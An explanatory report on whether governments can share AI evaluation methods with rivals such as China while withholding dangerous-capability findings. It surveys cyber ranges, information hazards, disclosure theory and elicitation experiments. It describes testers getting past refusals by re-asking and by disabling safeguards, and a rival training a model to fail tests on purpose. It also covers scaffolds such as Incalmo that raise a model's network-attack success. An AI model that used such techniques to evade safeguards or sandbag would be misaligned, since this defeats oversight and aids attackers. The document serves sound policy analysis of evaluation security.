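# Sharing AI evaluation methods while withholding dangerous-capability findings

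## What an AI evaluation contains, from statistics to results

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, or help a person do it, such as breaking into a computer network or making a chemical weapon. Governments and AI developers run these tests, often before a model is released. An evaluation method is the way they design, run, score and analyse a test. A capability finding is what they learn about a particular model, for instance that it completed a given cyberattack in a test network. Many people think governments can share the methods, even with rival states, while keeping the findings to themselves.

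On 10 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). "Best practices" could mean a formula for error bars, or it could mean the prompts and software that got the best performance from a model, which would be much more useful to a rival.

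### Who runs the tests

The main public tester in the United States is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the standards agency NIST. Its earlier reports carry its former name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which changed after President Trump ordered federal agencies in 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The center leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its mandate also includes assessing adversaries' systems and developing evaluation methods with the Defense and Energy Departments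 and the intelligence agencies, so intelligence agencies helped develop some of the methods it might one day discuss with Beijing.

CAISI depends on developers' consent for access. NIST has announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the center test models before release. The center receives $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that by November 2026 the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

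The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that has tracked the cyber capabilities of advanced models since 2023. Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the network of AI Safety Institutes, which writes common guidance for its members. Developers also test their own models and publish some of their findings at release. In China, several research bodies do this work, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

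### "The Last Ones", a test network

UK AISI began its cyber testing with public capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a small system to retrieve a hidden string of text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, wrote that these challenges have little realism and limited complexity, and poorly represent the monitoring that real defenders do. UK AISI notes that even the expert-level puzzles test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines and can take skilled people days or weeks.

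The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a cyber range, which is a simulated network whose machines, services and security holes experts have arranged into a chain of attack. It imitates a company's network, with about 20 hosts (individual machines) on four subnets (separate segments of the network). The attack has 32 steps and starts when the intruder first has access to the network. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. The model under test works alone, and its score is the number of steps it completes.

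The range is easier than a real company, as its builders acknowledge. It has no defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. Its designers also made sure that a path to the end exists, which a real intruder can't count on. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) therefore concludes from a completed run only that the model can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems when someone directs it to and gives it initial access. In early 2025, Ghanem had spoken of ranges with defensive tooling, which "The Last Ones" lacks.

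Someone could share any or all of seven layers of information from this evaluation: statistical and reporting practice, testing software, elicitation techniques, tasks and answer keys, threat models and thresholds, the scores of named models, and transcripts containing the working outputs. The list runs roughly from general to specific, and from what is already public to what almost nobody would publish.

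### Statistics, reporting and software

CAISI concedes that many evaluations of AI systems lack a precise statement of what they measured. *NIST AI 800-3*, which NIST's *New Report* summarises, addresses part of this problem by separating two things that a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, might mean. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on exactly those questions, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider universe of similar questions. The usual error bar divides the spread of the scores by the square root of the number of questions, so a model that solves half of 70 tasks has a standard error of about six percentage points. This error bar is sound for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

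NIST also recommends statistical models that estimate a system's ability and each question's difficulty together. Item response theory, which comes from the design of school examinations, puts the two on one scale in a similar way. In its simplest form, a model of ability *a* that meets a task of difficulty *d* solves it with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(a − d)/400)).

The 400 is the scaling that UK AISI and CAISI use in their joint work. It means that a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. A model with an even chance of solving a task would solve it about 91% of the time if its score rose by 400 points.

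Two models with the same average score can pose different risks. NIST's analysts looked at two sets of reasoning problems on which the tested models averaged roughly 83%. On one set, the models' results on the same question were fairly consistent, and the questions differed more in difficulty. On the other, results on the same question varied more between attempts. An attacker who can retry would much prefer a model whose results vary, because a failed attempt is more likely to succeed when repeated. For "The Last Ones", this layer consists of choices such as running each model ten times and showing the worst and best runs beside the average.

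A rival would learn from all this to measure more carefully, but not how to attack a network or which model could do it. The rival can read most of the material anyway. For example, CAISI released a draft of its testing practices, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, for public comment until the end of March 2026.

Testing software is nearly as harmless to share. UK AISI's open-source package, Inspect, loads a task, gives the model an isolated computer to work in, logs what happens and computes the score. It also runs the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a UK AISI team, describes a scaffold of standard design whose main tools are a command line and Python. A rival that adopts Inspect saves engineering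 time. The package can't test anything without tasks, but a good scaffold can help a model do real work as readily as it helps the model complete a test.

### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. Testers need it because a failure may only mean that the model ran out of time. McFadyen and colleagues used three simple techniques to rule that out. They raised the budget of tokens, the fragments of text in which models read and write, to roughly 10 to 1,000 times the usual level. When the record of an attempt grew past 130,000 tokens, the model summarised its earlier work and continued from the summary. It could also submit an answer, learn whether it was right and try again, up to 999 times. On "The Last Ones", the budget was 100 million tokens a run, and the model was told whether it had finished the attack but got no hints about partial progress.

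The other obstacle is safeguards, the refusals that developers train into a model and the filters they place around it to block harmful help. UK AISI and CAISI tested American closed models with the system-level safeguards switched off, which is access that ordinary users do not have. Testing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, takes less arranging. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* mentions one that occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

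That last detail is both a test method and a way round a safeguard. The whole layer is similarly dual-use, because whatever makes a model do better in a test may also make it do better in practice, and a rival could apply it to its own models or to any open one. This would not take a state's resources. UK AISI put the price of a full 100-million-token run at roughly $85 on two of the closed models it tested. How much a rival would gain depends on the technique. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept theirs general and easy to reproduce, to establish a lower bound on what models can do. Methods tuned to one model and one kind of attack would probably help a rival far more, and testers have the most reason to withhold them.

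### Tasks, answer keys and threat models

Testers keep tasks private for two reasons, which people often confuse. One is that models learn from their training data, so a published test soon measures what they have memorised. NIST's new general testing programme keeps its datasets from developers for this reason, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* explains. The other reason is that the content of the tasks may itself be dangerous.

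DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale keeps them unpublished so that no model has seen them, which makes DualChem a private test set. Scale wants to measure uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than without it, especially for novices.

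Some evaluations are public, including ExploitBench, which consists of 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, and UK AISI and CAISI both use it.

A rival that had the tasks could train a model to pass them, or to fail them on purpose. In "The Last Ones", the task is the network itself and the answer key is the path through it. Its dimensions (32 steps, four subnets, about 20 hosts) reveal very little, but a complete copy of the range could be used to train attacking agents. There may be ways to let others use a test without giving them a copy. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI is working with the organisation OpenMined on evaluations in which the parties cannot share models, data or benchmarks for reasons that include national security.

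The tasks are based on a threat model, an account of who might do harm, with what skill and access, and where an AI model would help them. According to Ghanem, UK AISI based the design of its ranges on this kind of analysis. The institute's shorter cyber tasks also incorporate a threat model, since they are graded by the expertise they require: that of a technically minded non-expert, an apprentice with one to three years in the field, a practitioner with three to ten, or an expert with more than ten. Success in the lowest grade is some evidence of what novices could do with a model's help, and success in the highest is some evidence of how much faster professionals might work. Such results can be compared with a threshold, a level of capability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or a government will add protections or hold a model back.

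A rival that read a threat model would learn which attacks the tester thinks are feasible and, by omission, which ones it has not thought about. In biology this could be worse than a leaked question, because a list of the points where amateurs usually fail would show an amateur where to look for help. A threshold shows how much capability the other side will tolerate before it acts. Withholding this layer also has a drawback, because two governments with no common idea of what counts as dangerous would have trouble using even the best shared statistics.

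### Scores and transcripts

A rival can use a named model's score to judge which system is worth stealing or renting, and how far behind its own models are. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of performance against computing budget. They think the high-budget end indicates what well-resourced actors could do, and the low-budget end indicates the potential for misuse by people with fewer resources. A rival could therefore also learn from the curve how much computing a capability requires. The same figures help defenders. UK AISI publishes its estimate of how long open models take to catch up with closed ones because defenders have that long to prepare, but an attacker can use the same estimate to work out how long to wait.

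The transcript is the full record of a run, including each command the model gave, each error it met and each piece of code it wrote. If the run succeeded, the transcript shows how to carry out the attack. How useful that is to an attacker depends on the target. The company in "The Last Ones" is fictional, so a transcript from it would help only to the extent that the techniques work on other networks. The transcript of a successful run on ExploitBench contains working attack code for a real browser engine, though a quick update may already have fixed the flaw.

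Transcripts are also what other scientists need most, because an outsider who receives only a score has to take it on trust. UK AISI points out that the number of steps a model completes cannot show whether it stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep a long plan going. Someone has to read what the model did to find out. Researchers can also use the records to answer questions that nobody had in mind when the test ran. For example, McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed their stored runs to see whether one long attempt or several shorter ones made better use of the same budget.

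### Where the proposed line falls

The proposal is to share the upper layers and withhold the lower ones. This is easy for the top and bottom layers, because statistical practice and testing software are already largely public, and no government has an obvious reason to give a rival working attack code. Elicitation techniques, tasks and threat models are harder to place. All three ordinarily count as methods, since they concern how testers design and run a test rather than any model's result. But each can reveal some of the knowledge that withholding the findings is meant to protect.

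The guidance that the Network's members have already agreed on mostly covers the statistics end of this range. NAAIMES (2026), the Network's practice document of July 2026, leaves out how to build an evaluation, how to interpret its results, adversarial testing of safeguards, and long-task tests of tool-using agents, such as "The Last Ones". Secrecy is probably not the reason, at least for the agent tests, because the document refers readers to public guidance on scaffolds and isolated test environments from NIST and from METR, an independent testing organisation.

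## Theoretical arguments for where to draw the line

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vocabulary in *Information Hazards* (2011) helps with the layers that are hardest to place. He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorted these hazards by the form the information takes and by its effects. Four of the forms fit AI evaluations: data, ideas, attention and templates.

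### Information hazards in the seven layers

A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In AI evaluation, the clearest case is a transcript that contains working attack code. Answer keys and scaffolds tuned to one model come close.

An idea hazard can cause harm without such detail. One of Bostrom's examples is the idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction, and he notes that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to succeed at it. A named model's score can have the same effect. A rival that learns that a model finished all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" has no instructions, but it knows that a similar effort with a similar model will probably succeed. Some elicitation techniques are also idea hazards. A one-sentence description would be enough for a competent engineer to rebuild the self-summarising that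 McFadyen and colleagues used, so testers who describe such a technique withhold very little by keeping back the code.

Attention hazards are subtler because they can arise from information that is already public. An attacker has to search through many possible ways to do harm to find a good one, so anything that narrows the search helps. Bostrom points out that the better defenders focus on their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary; a threat model is one example of such a conclusion.

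Publishing test questions can carry some risk even when the answers are withheld. *Hashmarks* (2023) describes tests whose questions are public but whose answers are published only as hashes, scrambled strings that let a test-taker check a guess without revealing the answer. The paper acknowledges that the readable questions could still draw people to particular dangerous topics. It cites non-state actors who pursued biological weapons only after their enemies had repeatedly expressed concern about how easy such weapons were to make.

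Template hazards come from things that people imitate. Bostrom's examples include the processes and organisational structures that one firm can copy from another. Statistical practice and testing software fit this category. Copying CAISI's whole routine would be harmful mainly if a government wanted to build an attacking system and needed a way to measure its progress.

Bostrom's types of information hazard don't match the division between methods and findings. A score is a finding and poses mainly an idea hazard, while a tuned scaffold is a method and poses a data hazard, which may well be worse. His typology can't settle what to withhold, because he set out to catalogue the harms, not to assess how common or serious they are or how they compare with the benefits of the information.

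The danger also depends on who receives the information. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) ties similar categories to the attacker's skill. Ready-to-use harmful software mostly helps people with minimal technical ability, detailed data helps people with some ability, and a pointer helps people who had not realised that the technology could serve them. A rival state has its own hackers and chemists, so it would gain little from a finished attack on a flaw that everyone has fixed, and more from a general technique that it could apply to its own best model. An amateur would probably gain more from the finished attack. A government that shares information with Beijing in confidence therefore runs one risk from Beijing's own use of it and a different risk from a leak.

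Bostrom warns that clumsy secrecy often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. For example, if a tester publishes cyber-capability results for ten models and withholds them for the eleventh, readers may infer that the eleventh has dangerous capabilities.

### Four risks of cooperating with a rival

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, asked specifically about states such as the US and China. They considered four risks:

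- Joint work could advance what the best AI systems anywhere can do, including dangerous things.
- It could advance the rival's strategic capabilities relative to one's own.
- It could expose secrets about other strategic technology. To estimate the threat that AI poses to a country's digital infrastructure, for instance, researchers may need to know that infrastructure in depth.
- It could give a hostile partner an opportunity to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software.

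They then rated four areas of research against these risks.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Advances the rival | Exposes other secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Minimal/moderate |

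Verification means technical ways of checking a claim about an AI system or the computers behind it, such as how much computing a developer used in training. It carries relatively little risk because the parties can limit themselves to claims that all of them already know about. For example, verification can confirm or refute that a developer trained a model on a given dataset, whereas finding out what data the developer used would be an assessment. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let one another fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre could still notice more than they came for, and a partner could plant a flaw in a jointly built checking tool and then feign compliance. The proposed remedy for planted flaws is to develop the tools in the open and pay people who find flaws.

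Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as companies' safety frameworks or a common definition of an AI incident. They rate lowest on every type of risk because they codify what all sides already know. The main risk is political, since states sometimes use standard-setting to favour their own industries.

Infrastructure ranges from testing packages to shared computing clusters. A partner could use a cluster for harmful work or tamper with it, which helps to explain the poor rating. By contrast, Bucknall and colleagues say that two general testing packages, UK AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, probably expose nothing sensitive. They also expect that cooperating on such software would not give a rival a clear metric to improve against or teach it elicitation techniques, which are both risks of sharing evaluation methods.

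They develop both points in their section on evaluations. Elicitation techniques could be "particularly sensitive" because a rival could apply them directly to improve its own systems. Their example is the instruction to "think step by step", which made language models much better at many tasks. It is useful in testing, and developers have since written it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. A test that quantifies a dangerous capability is a separate concern, because anyone trying to build a system with that capability could use the test to guide development.

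Yet neither point explains the highest rating in the evaluations row, which is for exposing other secrets. Tests of chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber capabilities draw on a great deal of specialist knowledge, and a partner who helps design them may learn it. If that is right, tasks and threat models may be more dangerous to share with a rival than prompts and scaffolds.

Bucknall and colleagues are less worried about other parts of evaluation. They think writing benchmarks together would give a partner few opportunities for harm, although joint testing could give it privileged access to the models. They see little danger of leaks in work on the theory of evaluation, and suggest that rivals could work together to make tests more reliable, for instance when a model may have seen the test questions in training. Rivals could also choose to test for harmless subjects, such as a model's tendency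 to produce false or biased content.

Evaluations are one of the two harder areas in this analysis, so it doesn't support the view that evaluation methods as a whole are safe to share with a rival. Bucknall and colleagues add that this is no reason to avoid cooperating on them, and no rating in the table is above moderate. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements rather than measurements, and they cover only the risks, since the paper does not weigh the benefits in each area.

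### What scientists have endorsed

Groups that include both Chinese and Western scientists have signed statements in favour of sharing safety research. The most relevant is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), which came out of an April 2025 conference of more than 100 participants. It describes "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers would find it in their own interest to share widely, and compares these with the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange. It lists risk evaluations among these areas, citing Bucknall, but the passage doesn't mention how much harder Bucknall and colleagues thought evaluations were than verification or protocols.

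On dangerous capabilities, Tegmark and colleagues almost reverse the usual proposal to share methods and withhold findings. They think a company or country that discovers a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse may want to tell others, so that they can reduce the risk. But they say methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities from a system, as opposed to just testing for them, "could be sensitive to share". They also say competitors might share carefully defined risk thresholds.

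The broader second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), lists contributors from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, Huawei, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI, all in their individual capacities. Nobody from CAISI is on the list. The executive summary describes research on managing AI's risks as "often" an area of mutual interest, at least outside sensitive intellectual property.

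The new edition's passage on dangerous capabilities has no warning about elicitation. Instead, Casper and Mindermann call better elicitation of harmful capabilities a research frontier, and say that improving such evaluations is a shared global interest that may be critical within months. They also want evaluation reports to document the elicitation procedure, but don't say in how much detail or for which readers. The missing warning doesn't necessarily mean the scientists changed their minds. If anything, the reason for it has grown stronger, because an elicitation technique reveals more as models become more capable. The same edition reports that some developers can no longer rule out a "high" level of risk from their models in cyberattacks or biological weapons.

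The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a smaller series of meetings whose participants include the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued after a meeting in Venice, calls on states to support AI safety institutes, emergency preparedness, a framework for safety assurance and independent research on verification. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* explains that the framework would require developers to satisfy their own country's authorities, with independent audits, before deploying a model above a set threshold. States would also need techniques for checking developers' safety claims. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* proposes common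 limits on AI development. Supporting verification and shared thresholds does not amount to supporting the exchange of elicitation techniques.

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, contains a simpler rule. It expects governments to classify some evaluations while scientists standardise others for open international use. That would divide evaluations by subject, so both the method and the results of a bioweapons knowledge test could be secret.

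Many of the same people are behind these endorsements. Bengio and Sören Mindermann co-wrote the paper with Bucknall and others, and both had leading roles in the two Singapore documents. Yao sat on the steering committee of the second. The statements are therefore better evidence of what one well-connected group of scientists thinks than of agreement among several independent groups. None of them commits a government to anything.

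### When disclosure helps defenders

Whether to publish a finding depends partly on whether attackers or defenders can do more with it. Open-source programmers tend to think that hiding a system's design gives no real security, while soldiers tend to think that loose talk gets people killed. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire argued that each belief is right under certain conditions. A pit covered with leaves stops the first intruder, but it won't stop the hundredth if intruders talk to one another. Secrecy is therefore more useful when attacks are rare, when attackers learn little from each attempt and when they can't pass on what they learn. It does little to protect popular software, because attackers can probe it thousands of times and share what they find.

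The same reasoning suggests treating open-weight and closed models differently. Anyone can run an open-weight model as often as they like, so a government that withholds findings about what the model can do is relying on nobody else discovering the same capabilities. Secrecy is more likely to work for a closed model with its safeguards switched off, because only the developer and a few testers can try it.

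In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe warned against simply borrowing the conclusions of software security. They argued that publication helps attackers only if they would otherwise have lacked the knowledge and are able to use it. It helps defenders if they have the resources to look for a solution, an effective one exists, and it can reach everyone who needs it. Publication is unusually helpful to defenders in software, because a company can write a patch and send it to millions of computers.

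A made-up example shows how much the speed of repair matters. R is the time attackers would take to discover a weakness themselves, and F is the time defenders need to fix it after learning of it. If the finder publishes at once, defenders are exposed for the whole of F. If the finder tells only the defenders, they are exposed for F − R, or not at all if they fix the weakness before attackers discover it. If R is 60 days and F is 14 days, as might happen with a browser flaw, publication causes 14 days of exposure that a private warning would have avoided. If R is three years and F is five, as might happen with a biological weakness that calls for a new vaccine, publication causes three more years of exposure than a private warning would. Telling nobody doesn't solve the problem, because defenders would start work only after the first attack and would again be exposed for the whole of F, though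 later.

Fixes in biology can be quick. If researchers find that a closed model can coach amateurs through a difficult laboratory step, the developer may be able to add a filter within days. If the model has open weights, nobody can recall the copies, and the remedies are slower, such as screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA around the world, which Casper and Mindermann list among their priorities. The case for publishing a finding therefore depends on how the developer released the model as well as on the field.

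A rival state complicates this because it is both an attacker and a defender. Chinese and American companies use much of the same software, so warning the Chinese government about a flaw would help protect Chinese companies but would also help Chinese hackers until everyone had the patch. Criminal misuse, the example Tegmark and colleagues chose, is easier because both governments mostly want the defenders to win.

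### The unilateralist's curse

Often several institutions hold the same finding, and any one of them can publish it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg argued in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that groups in this position tend to act too often even if every member means well, because the member with the most optimistic view of the consequences decides for everyone. Suppose five holders each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous finding safe to release. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so at least one releases it about 41% of the time. With ten holders, that rises to about 65%.

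One response is to limit the number of people who hold the finding. With two holders, the chance of a mistaken release falls to 19%. This is the argument for secrecy, and it works when few people can obtain the finding, for instance when it comes from an unreleased model. It works poorly for open-weight models, because anyone with suitable tasks and a computing budget can reproduce the finding, and no government controls how many people do.

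The holders could also decide together. If the five go by majority vote, a mistaken release requires at least three of them to be wrong at once, which happens less than 1% of the time. Majority voting also helps when the finding is a warning that should be published. If any holder can block publication and each has a 10% chance of wrongly doing so, the warning stays hidden 41% of the time. A majority vote again brings the error below 1%. The curse is thus an argument for agreed rules and against letting any one party decide for the rest, whether by publishing or by vetoing. It supports secrecy only where the holders have good reason to think that release would be harmful.

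The vote would help less in practice than it does here, because real testers share evidence and assumptions. If all five relied on the same mistaken threat model, they would be wrong together, and the chance of a mistaken release would be 10% with or without a vote.

The calculation also assumes that everyone who holds the finding has good intentions. CAISI, UK AISI and the developers whose models they test plausibly meet that condition, at least for dangerous findings. They would benefit from common rules on publishing elicitation techniques and tasks as well as scores, because otherwise the most permissive of them determines what gets published. The US and Chinese governments don't share a goal to the same degree. If the five holders gave the finding to a sixth who was just as careful, the chance of a mistaken release would rise from 41% to 47%. If the sixth were a rival, the larger worry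 would be deliberate use, which the calculation leaves out. A rule could restrain such use only if each side could check that the other was following it.

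## Experiments on elicitation: when a test method adds capability

Bucknall and colleagues' warning about elicitation was a judgement, but experiments can test part of it. If researchers keep the model fixed and change only the method, any difference in score beyond chance comes from the method. The danger of sharing the method depends on whether anyone could use the gain outside the test.

Some methods only correct a measurement error, in which a broken tool or a wrong setting kept the test from detecting something the model could already do. Other methods add capability, letting people who adopt them get the model to do things they couldn't get it to do before. A rival could use either kind to measure a model, but only the second kind could also help it attack.

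UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, describes the aim of elicitation as to "unlock or enhance" a model's latent abilities, which covers both revealing abilities and improving them. Its examples are prompts that encourage a model to plan or to break a task up, tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, scaffolds, and groups of models that criticise one another's work. Testers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on a small set of examples. UK AISI calls elicitation part science and part craft, and says that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. It cited research in which such techniques improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. That estimate is now old, and later experiments have measured particular techniques more directly.

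### Repairing the test

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 tasks in which a model works at a computer's command line. Its developers had reviewed it extensively before release, but Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found faults in 28 of the tasks. In just over half of those, the grading code didn't match the instructions. One grading program failed any solution that altered a database file by a single byte, although the instructions didn't forbid it. Other tasks depended on outside software or web pages that had since changed, or allowed too little memory or time for the correct solution to run reliably.

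Buchanan and colleagues repaired the tasks and ran 19 agents, each a model paired with a scaffold, on both versions. Individual scores changed by up to 12 percentage points, but the ranking of the agents hardly changed. On the trend line they fitted, a score of 60% on the old version corresponds to about 64.5% on the new one. Five tasks accounted for most of the change on the repaired tasks. Their pass rates rose from 15% or less to over 50%, largely because the old graders had rejected valid solutions. Some other repairs made tasks stricter, and the two weakest agents scored lower on the new version.

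These repairs don't make any model more capable, so a rival would learn nothing from them useful for an attack. Chinese and American researchers already exchange them in public. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, published its own corrected version of Terminal-Bench, and Buchanan and colleagues built on it, including the 11 tasks Z.ai had flagged.

METR (2026) found a similar fault while comparing scaffolds. Its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. METR noticed this only by reading the transcripts of tasks on which one scaffold had done much worse than another. Testers who exchange scores without transcripts may therefore miss each other's errors.

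### Larger budgets and repeated attempts

Time limits can also hide what a model can do. At Terminal-Bench's standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, than with Terminus-2, a general one. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared. For a smaller version of the model, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex had mainly made the models faster. An attacker with plenty of time would gain little from that, but one who had to finish before the defenders noticed might gain a lot.

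McFadyen and colleagues ran the broadest controlled comparison of budgets. They gave six models the same scaffold on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with up to 100 tasks in each and ten runs per task. The table shows the average gain from raising the usual token budget and the gain from letting a model keep submitting answers after its first. These gains overlap, so they can't be added.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tried (tokens) | Gain from larger budget (points) | Gain from further answers (points) |
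|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

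The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. Gains on the two software benchmarks were small, partly because testers already allow large budgets on them.

Some of these gains would not carry over to ordinary use. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model answer again added 25.2 points when it was told whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when it was not, and a person with a real question has no answer key to give that feedback. McFadyen and colleagues also credited each run with its best answer, even if the model later replaced it with a worse one. When they counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

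Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that a hacker can usually tell at once whether an attack has worked, because it either gives access or it doesn't. Telling a model whether it succeeded may therefore be quite realistic in a cyber test, though it may overstate the model's ability in a medical test.

Larger token budgets also make a big difference in cyber tests. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimated that a leading model with 2.5 million tokens per task has an 80% success rate on tasks that take a skilled human roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, it has the same success rate on tasks that take roughly 14 hours. No model that UK AISI tested finished "The Last Ones" on fewer than 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports steady gains from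 larger budgets on two simulated networks, with no sign of a plateau, across seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026.

Larger token budgets are inexpensive. UK AISI and the company Irregular ran private cyber tasks for AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026). About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and the average run at the higher limit cost around $10. A government that advised Beijing to test with more tokens would reveal very little, since anyone who pays for tokens knows they can buy more.

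### General scaffolds

Developers put a lot of work into the scaffolds they sell, but METR found no clear advantage over its own plain ones when it tested two models. It measured the length of software task that each model could complete with METR's scaffold and with the developer's product. Claude Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in a simple loop of acting and reading the result. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of METR's resamples of the data, while GPT-5 in Codex came out ahead of METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed its result, so the large gains that UK AISI found on cyber tasks may not hold for all software work.

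In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found larger effects on general assistant tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. An independent researcher, he registered his predictions before running five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. One scaffold was a simple loop, one planned first and then acted, and one divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst, while the difference for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points.

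The 28-point gap leaves out runs spoiled by a software fault, and falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simple loop also had a different set of tools, so the scaffold's structure may not explain the whole gap. Still, Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but he did not find this. On the harder questions, the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from the more structured scaffolds.

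The two studies used different tasks and scaffolds, so their results don't contradict each other. Testers can't easily predict whether a general scaffold will add a lot of capability or none, so they have reason to try several. The techniques are already public, because Claude Code and Codex are on sale and Starace released his code.

### Attack scaffolds and further training

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scaffold for attacking networks, developed at Carnegie Mellon University with a researcher from Anthropic. The team tested it on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines and counted an attack as successful if it captured at least one important machine or set of data. With Incalmo, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks, compared with 3 when it used the best of the other systems they tried. The successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at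 most $15 in model fees. Much smaller models also succeeded in most of the networks when they had Incalmo, so the scaffold mattered more than model size.

Incalmo clearly adds capability, since it does much of the technical work that the models had been getting wrong. The score measures the model and the toolkit together, and someone who obtained the toolkit would get most of the gain.

It is less clear how much of the gain would hold outside the laboratory. Describing an earlier version, Anthropic says that some of the tools were built specifically for the research scenarios, and that an attacker would need new ones to threaten real networks. Incalmo was also designed around known vulnerabilities, which a well-run company may have patched.

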